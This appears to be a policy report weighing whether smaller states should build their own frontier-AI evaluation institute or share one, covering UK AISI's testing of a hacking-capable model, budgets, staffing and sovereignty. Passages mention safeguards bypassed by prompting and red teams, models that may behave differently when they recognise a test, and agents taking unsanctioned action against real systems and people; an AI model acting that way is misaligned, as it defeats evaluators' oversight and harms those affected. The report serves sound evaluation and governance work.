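# Should smaller states build their own AI evaluation institute or share one?

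## What a state evaluation body does and the ways to obtain one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering chemistry questions and drafting letters. Last year's frontier model may be quite ordinary this year, so legislators who want a fixed threshold use the amount of computation that went into training. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares two such thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 reserves the word "frontier" for models above 10^26 training operations, while the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25, a tenth of that.

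Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models. Every other state has to deal with products whose makers it can neither license nor tax. This report calls all of those states smaller, whatever their population, though some can afford much more than others. They include Germany, with about 84 million people, and the much less wealthy Estonia, with about 1.4 million, neither of which hosts a frontier developer. Britain is also included because Google DeepMind, though headquartered in London, has an American owner.

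An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. An evaluation institute is a government-backed body that tests frontier models, whether its name mentions safety, security or measurement. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues for having one because developers test their own models without a common standard, and because national security tests require very sensitive knowledge, which only governments can use.

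### One evaluation from start to finish

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, but kept it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit flaws in computer networks around the world. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was the only government body outside the United States to test it, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

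Such a test begins with an agreement, because UK AISI has no right of access to any model. It asks for the models it thinks most likely to be dangerous, based on factors such as the computing power behind them and how widely available they will be, and the developer can refuse. The two sides also have to agree on what each may learn about the other. The testers want a guarantee that the developer will not log their questions, because it could train its next model on them. The developer wants to know enough about the method to trust the result.

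Much of the work comes before anyone tests the model. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a form of preregistration in which testers write down the tasks, the scoring rules, the human comparison and a draft of the report, and senior staff review and approve them in advance. Release dates put testers under time pressure, and preregistration leaves less to argue about during testing.

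Testers design an evaluation by first mapping a path to harm. For an attack that takes over a company's network, they ask which steps it involves, which of those steps stop an ordinary criminal, and whether a model could help with them. They then choose among several methods. Automated question sets are quick, and a second model can mark the answers once human experts have calibrated its marking. In agent tasks, the model gets software tools and works through a long job by itself. In red teaming, specialists try by hand to extract harmful help from the model. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as a search engine. These studies come closest to what a minister wants to know, but they are slow and hard to do well. UK AISI planned to run the quick tests first, in one to two weeks including the report, and to bring in experts for several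 weeks only if something alarming turned up.

The testers evaluated Mythos Preview on hacking. Some tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Others were attacks on simulated networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a company's systems. The testers gave the model ten attempts at it, each limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write. They repeat a test because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

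The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025.

Figures like these mean little without a human baseline. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, but this estimate isn't based on timing real hackers. When testers do recruit people, their choices about the recruits' expertise, time limit, internet access and incentives affect the baseline, and therefore how dangerous a model appears.

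The last step, interpreting the results, is where it is easiest to go wrong. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody has given it a way in. The model never finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which concerns industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so its failure is poor evidence about industrial systems. Its performance was also still improving at the token limit, so the scores are a lower bound on its ability.

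UK AISI gives different versions of its findings to different readers. Developers learn about weaknesses in their safeguards. The Star describes how the institute's red team got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and how companies use such results to repair their systems. Government departments and security agencies receive findings relevant to their own preparations, including some that the institute never publishes. The public gets a selection, which for Mythos Preview came with advice to organisations about security updates, access controls and logging. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was then called, wrote that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe" and that release decisions remain with the companies.

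### What each level of access lets a tester find out

The lowest level of access is the public interface that any customer uses. This is enough to study how the released model behaves and whether attacks can get past its refusals. But it is a poor way to measure capability, because when the model refuses, the tester does not learn what it could have answered.

For that reason UK AISI asks for a "helpful only" version of the model, one without the training that makes it refuse requests. It also asks to be able to switch other safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen material). Comparing the versions with and without safeguards also shows how much of the protection comes from the safeguards, which have often been weak. In the institute's 2023 tests, users got past some of them immediately with basic prompting, and more sophisticated techniques took a couple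 of hours. Testing a model with its safeguards off is therefore a fair guide to what a determined attacker will eventually get out of it.

Reasoning traces are the working text that many models generate before they answer. Developers often show customers only a summary. With the full trace, a tester can investigate whether a model failed because it lacked the skill, declined the task, or treated the exercise as a test and behaved accordingly. UK AISI researches this last possibility because if a model behaves well only when tested, every other result would be misleading. Traces are only evidence of why a model failed, because the text may not match the computation that produced the answer.

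The weights are the numbers, set by training, that make up the model. A tester who has them can run the model on the state's own machines without the developer watching, retrain it, examine its internal workings, and repeat the test years later on exactly the same model. For open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, any state with enough hardware already has this level of access. For other models, the weights are the developer's most valuable property.

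According to The Star, UK AISI's researchers don't receive information about how a developer trained a model. They do ask for regular technical discussions with the developer's testers, including the results of internal tests, which they can use to check their own results.

### What the work requires

A state that wants to do all this needs software engineers to build the tests, and biologists, chemists, hackers and psychologists who can recognise a dangerous answer. It also needs computing power. Testing one model on one simulation, The Last Ones, can use up to a billion tokens over ten attempts of up to 100 million each.

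A state evaluation body needs secure premises and systems because its testers hold trade secrets about unreleased products and working methods for misuse. UK AISI gives each major developer and each pre-release test a code name and restricts each to a list of named people. Testers can also lose control of the tests. Schwab and colleagues cite the institute's July 2026 account of nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

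Classified knowledge is much harder to buy than the earlier items on this list. Judging whether a model's advice on a pathogen would really help an attacker may depend on what intelligence agencies know about attackers, and a state without that knowledge can't get it by hiring. A relationship with the developers is even harder to obtain, because it depends on the willingness of the developer and the consent of the state where it is based.

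### The British model and its copies

UK AISI began as a government taskforce in April 2023. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety, and took its present name in February 2025. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found that the institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan were all technical bodies inside government, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Besides running evaluations, these institutes do research, help develop standards and work with their counterparts abroad. Critics cited in the paper worry that the institutes' closeness to industry, though productive so far, could make them lose their impartiality.

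British observers are more troubled by the institute's lack of power now than they were at the start. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute highly effective but stresses that it cannot compel any company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as the second of ten gaps in British policy. A month earlier, a minister had confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, after reports that the White House had asked two developers to hold theirs back (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

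Other governments have nevertheless copied this model, including its lack of powers. Schwab and colleagues read the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, with data up to 30 July 2026. Eleven have an evaluation body: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and the European Union. Only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The other ten can publish their findings or pass them on, but they can't make a developer change a model because of them.

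The law on these bodies is just as limited. The researchers counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification. Six are binding, and two apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act. In their abstract, they state that no binding duty of this kind exists outside the EU, which seems inconsistent with their own count. Most of the provisions (90 of 136) provide for self-assessment by the party being tested.

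Schwab and colleagues infer that what is missing outside the EU is authority rather than capability. Their data can support the claim about authority but not the one about capability, because they recorded the powers each body holds on paper and, as they acknowledge, not whether it has the staff, budget or technical skill to use them. A place among the eleven may imply little. For example, the study counts a Swiss institute but found no Swiss provision on evaluating general-purpose models. The sample also leans towards sizeable economies and regional leaders, and no EU member smaller than France or Germany has its own row. The study shows that the British form has spread, but not whether ten more institutes can do what UK AISI did with Mythos Preview.

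### Seven ways to obtain the capacity

Copying Britain is one of several options, which are ordered here roughly by how much effort they require, starting with what a state can do most easily alone and ending with what demands the most from everyone involved.

1. Use published results only. Anyone can read the AI Security Institute's finding that models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. This costs nothing, but UK AISI publishes a selection, keeps details of its method confidential, and chooses its questions with Britain in mind. The results also age quickly, as the jump on expert hacking tasks from nothing to 73% in about a year shows.

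2. Build a small unit that interprets the work of others. Its staff would notice that The Last Ones had no defenders, and would ask whether the hospitals and power companies at home have any. The usual term for this skill is absorptive capacity, the in-house ability to understand, check and use findings from elsewhere. Such a unit could also run modest tests of its own on public models, since UK AISI has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.

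3. Make a bilateral arrangement. The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share model access and research, and exchange staff. Each side had a testing body to offer, and a state without one would have to bring something else, such as rare expertise or a language that the partner can't cover.

4. Join network testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings national institutes together, and some members design a test jointly and run it on the same models. It had ten members when it first met in late 2024, by the AI Security Institute's count, under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Kenya belongs to it without appearing among the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, so a full institute is evidently no condition of entry.

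5. Share a regional body with legal powers. The EU AI Office is the only case: it supervises general-purpose models for all 27 member states, and it can demand information and impose fines.

6. Build a full national institute on the British pattern, with its own testers, secure systems and agreements with developers.

7. Create a new international institution. Campaigners for international "red lines" in AI want a body with the power to audit developers and certify that they comply. Schwab and colleagues found nothing of the kind in the law of any jurisdiction they studied.

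Options 3, 4, 5 and 7 are forms of pooling, in which two or more states pay for, staff or use the same capacity. Most of the seven options can be combined. France, for example, has the AI Office through its EU membership, its own evaluation body, a place in the Network, and a research partnership with UK AISI that began in February 2024. The small interpreting unit belongs in nearly every combination, because someone at home has to work out what a foreign or shared finding means for the country's own hospitals, banks and ministries.

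Some combinations compete for staff, because a specialist who works in the national institute isn't available to the shared one, and a country of 1.4 million people may have only a handful of specialists. A state also can't gain legal power by combining voluntary arrangements.

EU members don't really have a choice about the fifth option, because the AI Act applies to them directly. Estonia already has the AI Office and still has to decide what to add. Singapore and Switzerland have no such regional body to join, and would have to persuade their neighbours to found one.

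## Costs, staff and computing power: when sharing saves money

A government trying to persuade its neighbours to found a joint institute will probably talk about cost first. The economic argument for sharing has two premises.

Most of an institute's spending doesn't depend on how many states use its results. The institute has to write test suites (collections of tasks with rules for scoring them), build secure rooms and systems, and employ a core team of engineers, hackers and biologists. Running the tests is also a shared cost, because a simulated attack run on a model for one government needn't be repeated for the next. Economists would call these costs fixed with respect to the number of states. They still recur over time, because new models keep arriving and old tests stop being useful, as UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks did in about a year.

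The other premise is that a finding is useful to every state that reads it. If a model can take over a small, weakly defended company network, that is as true in Tallinn as in London, and Estonia can use the result without making it less useful to Latvia. This applies only to findings that the institute shares, and UK AISI keeps some of its findings private.

### The formula

Let F be the yearly cost of all the work one institute can do for every state at once. Let v be what each state must spend at home either way, for example on people who work out what a finding means for its hospitals. If n states each build their own institute, they pay n(F + v) in total. If they share one, they pay F + nv + C, where C is the cost of coordination, including negotiating, vetting each other's staff, running secure channels and agreeing on what to test. Sharing therefore saves (n − 1)F − C, which is positive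 whenever (n − 1)F is larger than C. The home cost v drops out because every state pays it in both cases.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institute has a fixed cost of €20 million a year, each of ten states has a home cost of €1 million whether or not it shares, and sharing adds a coordination cost of €5 million. With separate institutes, the states would pay 10 × 21 = €210 million a year, or €21 million each. With a shared one, they would pay 20 + 10 + 5 = €35 million, or €3.5 million each. Sharing would save money as long as coordination cost less than €180 million a year.

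The €175 million saving is somewhat overstated because it assumes that all ten states would otherwise build a full institute. Only states that had already decided to do so would save money by sharing. Most small states would otherwise spend nothing, or €1 million on a few people who read British reports. For them, sharing is a new expense of €2.5 million or more, and their finance ministers will want to know what it buys that the published reports don't.

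Coordination costs may also grow faster than membership. Suppose each pair of members must reach its own understandings about secrets and staff, at a cost of €1 million per pair. Ten members form 45 pairs, which raises the cost per state from €3.5 million to €7.5 million. With 27 members there are 351 pairs, and each state pays almost €15 million. On these assumptions, the cost per state is lowest with about six members, and at forty members sharing costs as much as going alone. A central secretariat lowers the cost because each member deals with it instead of with every other member. If that costs €1 million per member, each state in a group of 27 pays under €3 million. A large group therefore needs a central institution, because loose arrangements among equals work best when they are small.

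The saving also depends on F staying high. UK AISI's Inspect software is free, and researchers publish many test suites. If a state could assemble a decent suite from free parts and run it for €500,000 a year, ten states would save only 9 × 0.5 = €4.5 million by sharing, less than the €5 million that coordination costs. Free tools weaken the case for pooling the simpler tests. They are less useful for harder tests, because a developer can train its model on any published question, and no one publishes a test that depends on secret knowledge of pathogens.

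### What governments spend

Real budgets give some idea of F. Britain's is by far the largest of those with a clear annual figure. The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. It lists its priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing separately, so the full cost is probably higher. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the institute a further £120 million but doesn't state a period, so this can't be converted into an annual sum.

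The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the federal standards agency NIST and has a small budget. Congress provided "up to" $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to text quoted by Federal Budget IQ. *NIST Budget Update* (2026), by NIST officials Gates and Szakal, puts the figure at $11 million and shows a request for $28 million in 2027. Congress may not grant that request, and the same plan would cut NIST's laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

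For the EU AI Office, headcounts are more informative than money, though the published figures conflict. The Commission told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Press reports from the summer of 2026 give lower numbers. Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 for the evaluation unit. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on Politico's reporting, gives 37. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish article, cites an AI researcher's estimate of about 35 people working on the most powerful models.

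Two other published figures measure something else. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people, but that total includes a second unit for regulation and compliance. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes an expansion by 38 people. AP may have mistaken the safety unit's current staff for new hires, since the numbers are so close, or it may mean the roughly 40 posts that Politis expects to open across both units during 2027. A reasonable estimate for the safety unit alone is between 35 and the low forties.

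Figures for the other institutes are older and less detailed. The best collection is in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a survey by the think tank Centre for Future Generations that describes the institutes as they were in 2024.

| Body | Money | Staff | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (UK AISI) | £66m a year; a further £120m over an unstated period | More than 100 technical staff | Undated, AI Security Institute; October 2026, HM Treasury |
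| United States (CAISI) | $11m; $28m requested for 2027 | About a dozen in 2024 | June 2026, Gates and Szakal; October 2024, Araujo and colleagues |
| EU AI Office | €46.5m to set up the whole office | More than 140, over 40 of them in the safety unit | 2024, Centre for Future Generations; 2026, Agence Europe |
| Canada | C$50m over five years | Not given | 2024, Centre for Future Generations |
| Singapore | S$50m set-up grant, made in 2022 | Not given | 2024, Centre for Future Generations |
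| Japan | Unclear | Not given | 2024, Centre for Future Generations |
| France | Unclear | Not given | 2024, Centre for Future Generations |
| Australia, Germany, South Korea | No substantial plans announced at the time | Not given | 2024, Centre for Future Generations |

The rows aren't directly comparable. Singapore's grant paid for a centre that does more than test frontier models, the EU sum covers an entire regulator, and Britain's covers research and more than £15 million in grants. Still, at the exchange rate The Star uses, UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget. There seems to be no standard price for an evaluation institute. F depends on what a government decides to attempt, and the €20 million in the example lies between the American and British budgets.

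A copy of UK AISI, at £66 million a year, would cost about 80 pence per resident in Germany and £47 in Estonia. Germany could easily afford this, so it would share an institute only for reasons other than money. The cost alone rules out the full British model for Estonia.

### What one evaluation costs

These budgets don't give the price of a single evaluation, but one can estimate it from its parts. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, the billion tokens allowed for ten attempts at The Last Ones would cost $10,000. Actual prices vary widely by model, and a developer may let testers use its model for free.

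Measuring a model's success rate more precisely costs more because it takes more attempts. Ten attempts leave a very wide margin of error, as the Mythos Preview result showed. To narrow it to ten percentage points either way for a model that succeeds about 30% of the time, testers would need about 80 attempts. These would use up to 8 billion tokens, or $80,000 at the assumed price, for one model on one simulation. Finding the model's full ability also requires a higher token limit, which multiplies the cost again. A small unit would find this expensive, but an institute with the budget in the table's first row could easily afford it.

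Expert time costs about as much as computing for a quick test, and far more for a thorough one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Expression of Interest*, a job advertisement, lists a mid-level technical post with a salary from £105,000, plus nearly £18,000 in employer pension contributions. Ten such people cost about £47,000 for two weeks, the longest AISI plans for a quick test, before office space and payroll tax. Studies that recruit members of the public or bring in specialists for several weeks cost extra.

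A quick evaluation of one model might cost about £100,000 once the tests exist. If UK AISI carried out a hypothetical twenty major evaluations a year, its budget would work out at £3.3 million for each. The difference pays for building the tests, researching better methods, maintaining security and keeping a team ready for when a developer calls. Running the tests is the cheap part, which supports the premise that most costs are fixed. A small state could therefore save a great deal by running someone else's tests, if the owner will share them.

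AI companies may donate some of the computing. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, a separate body that will look for biological threats, gets £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. An evaluation institute with a similar arrangement would have much lower costs, but it would depend on the companies it tests for most of its computing.

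### Who pays when everyone can read the result

If one good evaluation serves everyone, each state would like another state to pay for it. Suppose an evaluation programme costs €20 million and is worth €6 million to each of ten states. The total benefit is €60 million, so the programme is worth running. But no single state will pay €20 million for a benefit of €6 million, and each hopes the other nine will pay instead, so without an agreement nobody runs the programme.

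Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser analysed this problem in military alliances in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), with NATO as their case. Each ally stops buying defence when an extra unit would cost more than it is worth to that ally, regardless of its value to the others. The largest ally values defence most and buys a lot. Smaller allies, already protected by that spending, have little reason to add their own. The alliance ends up with too little defence, and the largest member pays more than its share.

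Jack Hirshleifer showed in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) that the outcome of a shared effort depends on how contributions combine. If each landowner on an island builds a stretch of sea wall, the wall is a weakest-link good, because the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Defense against a single incoming missile is a best-shot good. Several batteries may fire, but one hit is enough, so only the best battery matters. Free riding is worse with best-shot goods because a second-rate contribution adds nothing.

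Evaluation looks mostly like the missile case. A state that spends €3 million on a mediocre test of a model that UK AISI has already tested well gets almost nothing for its money. Developers may also reinforce the leading institute's advantage. Some told the Centre for Future Generations that they chose to work with UK AISI because it did the best work. This evidence is anecdotal, but if it holds generally, the leading institute gets more access to models, which improves its work and leads developers to give it still more access.

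The budgets fit the theory only in part. Olson and Zeckhauser would predict that the United States, with the largest economy and most of the developers, pays the most, but it pays about an eighth of what Britain does. CAISI's budget may understate American effort, because intelligence and defence agencies can test models out of public view and the developers test their own. Britain has a reason to pay even though everyone else reads the results for free, because influence goes to the country that runs the tests. *Budget Bytes*, from techUK, an industry association that had lobbied for the extra £120 million, praises the British institute as "a genuine source of technical expertise and influence".

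A smaller state can use the work Britain publishes without contributing to it, but then it has no say in what Britain tests or publishes. A future British government could also cut the budget without consulting countries such as Estonia.

Compulsory contributions prevent free riding more reliably. The EU's AI Office is funded from the common budget, so no member can withhold its share of the cost and still benefit. States outside the Union can still free ride on whatever the office publishes. Making contributions compulsory also doesn't settle how much money the office should get. In an early 2025 article, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted more than 200 people implementing the AI Act, when he counted about 30. The think tank Pour Demain later recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office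 Actually Have?* reports. The Commission's own figure for the safety unit is about a quarter of that. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported continuing complaints about resources in October 2026.

Using findings works differently from producing them. If a power grid crosses three countries and one of them ignores a warning about attacks by AI agents, the other two may also lose power. This is Hirshleifer's sea wall case. Richer states therefore have a selfish reason to help pay for the small unit (v in the formula) in a poorer neighbour, even if they already have an excellent institute of their own.

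### When states want different things

The formula treats the shared institute's work as a perfect substitute for what each state would have done itself. Wallace Oates explained in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972) why that is often wrong. If central provision is no cheaper, and one region's services don't benefit another, then regions do at least as well, and usually better, when each chooses its own level of service than when all receive the same one. Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore based a theory of borders on a similar tradeoff in *The Size of Nations* (2003). A larger country spreads the cost of public goods over more taxpayers, but more of its citizens end up with policies they didn't want.

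To add this to the formula, let h be the money value of what each state loses because the shared institute follows a common agenda instead of that state's own. Sharing is then worthwhile if (n − 1)F is larger than C + nh. In the example of ten states, this holds as long as h is below €17.5 million per state. A full institute with its home unit costs €21 million, so the common agenda would have to be nearly useless to a member before that member did better alone.

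The answer changes for cheap tests that matter locally. Estonia urgently needs to know whether a model's safeguards hold when a user writes in Estonian, but the question matters little to Singapore. Suppose a language test costs €1 million a year. If ten states replaced their ten tests with a single shared one, they would save €9 million and spend €5 million on coordination, a net saving of €400,000 each. They would be worse off overall if each lost more than that from having a test that didn't fit. In practice, a safeguard test in the wrong language is worth close to nothing, so each state should run its own or share one with a state that uses the same language.

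Oates's conditions also favour sharing the expensive tests. His result assumes that services in one region don't benefit others, whereas a finding about a model's hacking ability benefits everyone who gets it. But members may disagree about which expensive tests to run. A state that worries mainly about election manipulation gains little from a shared institute that spends its budget on pathogens, and if it is small, it will probably be outvoted. Even if the average loss is €2 million per state, one member can lose almost everything it paid for.

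### What a second opinion is worth

A second institute can catch dangers that the first one misses. It would be a waste if evaluation were purely a best-shot good, meaning that only the best single effort counts. Suppose each institute has a 20% chance of missing a particular danger. If they work independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

A second evaluator helps less if both tend to miss the same dangers. For example, if they use the same test suite and it has no task that reveals a danger, both will miss it. If each evaluator misses a danger with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is r, the probability that both miss it is p² + rp(1 − p). Here r ranges from 0, when the misses are independent, to 1, when the evaluators always fail together. With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the probability is 0.12, compared with 0.04 for independent evaluators. At r =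 1 it is 0.2, the same as with one evaluator, so the second adds cost without reducing the risk of a miss.

There are good reasons to expect a fairly high correlation in practice. Institutes can build their tests on the same software, Inspect, so a fault in it may affect them all. Many of their staff come from the same few companies and bring the same ideas about what is dangerous. And if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a second test of a familiar type may produce the same false reassurance. Nobody has measured the correlation between real institutes, and the 0.2 is invented too.

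Some evidence suggests that second testers find problems. The Star reports that UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, even though the large developers have their own safety teams. Either those teams missed the gaps or the companies knew about them and went ahead, and a government would want to know in both cases.

Whether a second institute is worth its cost depends on the stakes. Suppose one major model appears each year, with a one-in-ten chance of a dangerous capability that would cost the ten states €2 billion, all of it avoidable with a warning. An independent second evaluator lowers the chance of a miss by 0.16, so it is worth 0.1 × 0.16 × €2 billion = €32 million a year, more than its €20 million cost. If the two evaluators' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second is worth only €16 million, less than it costs. Its value therefore depends heavily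 on how differently it tests models.

The benefit of adding another evaluator also falls quickly. A second independent evaluator lowers the risk of a miss by 16 percentage points, a third by about 3, and a fourth by less than 1. False alarms accumulate too, and ministers who hear too many will stop listening to warnings. If each evaluator has a 5% chance of raising the alarm over a harmless model, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% with two evaluators and 40% with ten.

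The argument from independence therefore supports two or three institutes for a group of states, not ten. In the example, two shared institutes with separate test suites would cost the ten states 40 + 10 + 5 = €55 million, about a quarter of the cost of ten national ones. A state that wants to contribute something of its own would do better to offer a test nobody else runs than to build a smaller version of Britain's institute.

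### Whether money or people run out first

All of this assumes that an institute can use its money to hire competent staff. UK AISI's *Expression of Interest* lists salaries of £65,000 to £145,000 for technical staff, with more possible for some senior roles. The Star reports that many staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages to join. The top of the ordinary range is about $195,000, roughly a tenth of a $2 million package.

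Britain reaches these salaries only by paying outside its normal scale. In the highest advertised band, base pay is £74,605 and a "technical allowance" adds £70,395, nearly half the total. From 2024 the Civil Service Commission, which normally enforces open competition for government jobs, also let the institute appoint people without it, within agreed limits. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that the institute's candidates were used to going from application to first day in about a week, and that the skills the institute wanted "could not be found across government".

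Staffing is still a problem. The AI Security Institute advertised a job, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, paying £44,620, for someone to help it recruit and keep "globally scarce talent".

The EU AI Office has less freedom in hiring and has struggled to fill senior posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office's safety unit had attracted some strong researchers from Oxford, Google and UK AISI, but that the office had not appointed a lead scientific adviser or a head of the unit. According to tportal, the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. The Commission then appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience as an EU official but no direct background in AI safety. Dagens PS attributes the slow recruitment largely to rigid EU pay scales. The EU's 27 states, with a common budget,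 have fewer than half as many people working on frontier models as one country that changed its hiring rules.

This weakens the simple case for pooling. More contributors bring more money, but money doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to hiring in Brussels. The founders of a shared institute set its employment rules when they create it. If they adopt the ordinary rules of an international civil service, adding a tenth or twentieth member will do little to help it hire.

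Yet scarcity also strengthens the case for sharing, because the cost formula applies to staff as well as money. Suppose a serious institute needs a core of 40 specialists, and each state needs three more at home to interpret the results. Ten states would need 430 specialists if each built its own institute, but only 70 if they shared one. UK AISI took about three years, with the prime minister's backing, to gather a little over a hundred technical staff. Ten smaller states could perhaps find the €210 million in the example, but they are very unlikely to find 430 specialists at government salaries. They would instead get ten weak institutes bidding against each other, and against Brussels and London, for the same candidates. The AI Office's hire from UK AISI is a small example of this competition.

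Only some of these specialists would move abroad for a job, though. London can attract people from other countries, such as the 25-year-old American who leads UK AISI's red team. Others have families, want to serve their own country, or could get a security clearance only at home. An Estonian hacker who would take a pay cut to work for the government in Tallinn might never consider moving to Brussels, so a shared institute there would miss out on that person. A successful shared institute could also hire away the three people in Tallinn who were supposed to explain its findings to the Estonian government.

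Whether a state runs short of money or staff first depends on its size. CAISI's $10 million would pay for about fifty people at Britain's top rate and leave nothing for computing, so money is still a significant limit at that level. Germany can afford much more and would run out of candidates before it ran out of money. Estonia would have trouble with both, and it would still have to find three people of its own even if the EU covered the full cost.

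## Sovereignty: what a state gives up by sharing

A government can accept the numerical case for sharing an institute and still refuse because it fears losing sovereignty. People in this debate use that word in several ways. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma*, from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, compares defining AI sovereignty to nailing jelly to a wall and urges governments to specify which dependencies they want to change. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, from the London think tank Chatham House, counts sharing sovereignty with other countries as one of four ways to gain more control over AI, so sovereignty in this sense does not require a country to do everything alone.

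A state that shares an evaluation body could lose its ability to judge risks for itself, the secrecy of its national weaknesses, its legal authority to act on a finding, and its independence from foreign suppliers and governments. An arrangement can take away one of these without affecting the others.

### Judgement and secrets

A state judges a risk for itself when its own people decide what to worry about, look at the evidence and reach a conclusion they could defend against a foreign expert. It can still do this when it shares test runs. If Estonia and Finland jointly pay for a simulated attack and both receive the full logs, each can interpret them differently. The same is true of bilateral swaps and of joint tests in the Network, provided that members get the data behind the score. A state loses this ability if it receives only the shared body's verdict, or agrees in advance to adopt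 it. It can also lose it unintentionally, if a finance minister closes the national team because the shared body exists.

By this standard, a state that stays out of a shared body and only reads British reports is worse off than most of that body's members. Estonia, for example, would give up no formal authority by doing this, but Britain would make every decision about the evaluations.

A shared institute can test for a member's specific weaknesses only if it learns that member's secrets. To test whether a model could shut down Estonia's power grid, for example, the testers need to know which controllers the grid uses, which software they run and where the old equipment is. Officials from other members may learn this too. Published results and general joint tests reveal no secrets, because they use invented networks such as The Last Ones. The risk of a leak grows with the number of members.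 If each member had an independent 2% chance of leaking something in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 4% with two members, 18% with ten and 42% with 27.

Having its own institute doesn't keep a state's secrets safe either. When a national institute tests an American model over the internet, its questions go to the developer's servers, and a question about a particular controller shows what the institute is worried about. Chatham House points out that the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data they store abroad. The developer can promise not to log the questions, but the institute has to rely on it to keep that promise.

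The members could give the shared body nothing secret, but it would then lack national security information. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, counts such information as an advantage of government institutes over developers. As a compromise, the shared body could build a generic simulation of a power grid, and each member could add its own equipment at home. This works best with open-weight models, which a state can run on its own machines.

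### Legal authority and independence

A state that shares voluntarily, for example by joining the Network or swapping results with Britain, gives up no legal authority. But under the EU's AI Act, only the European Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so Estonia can't use those rules to fine an American developer. In return, Estonia has a share in a power that covers a market of about 450 million people, whereas alone it could threaten a developer with the loss of only 1.4 million customers.

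EU members also keep a good deal of authority. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to make OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about a month. A state can keep a model out of its ministries or order its grid operator to disconnect a machine. In the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, any AI duties mostly fall on deployers, purchasers, platforms and supervised firms. So smaller states mostly use the kind of authority that pooling leaves with them.

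Independence is the hardest of the four to achieve, whether a state builds its own institute or shares one. Either way, testers need the developer to agree and the developer's home state not to object. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts how a US directive in June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users. Sharing adds a dependence on partners, above all on the host country. It may slightly reduce dependence on developers, because ten states asking together are harder to refuse than one.

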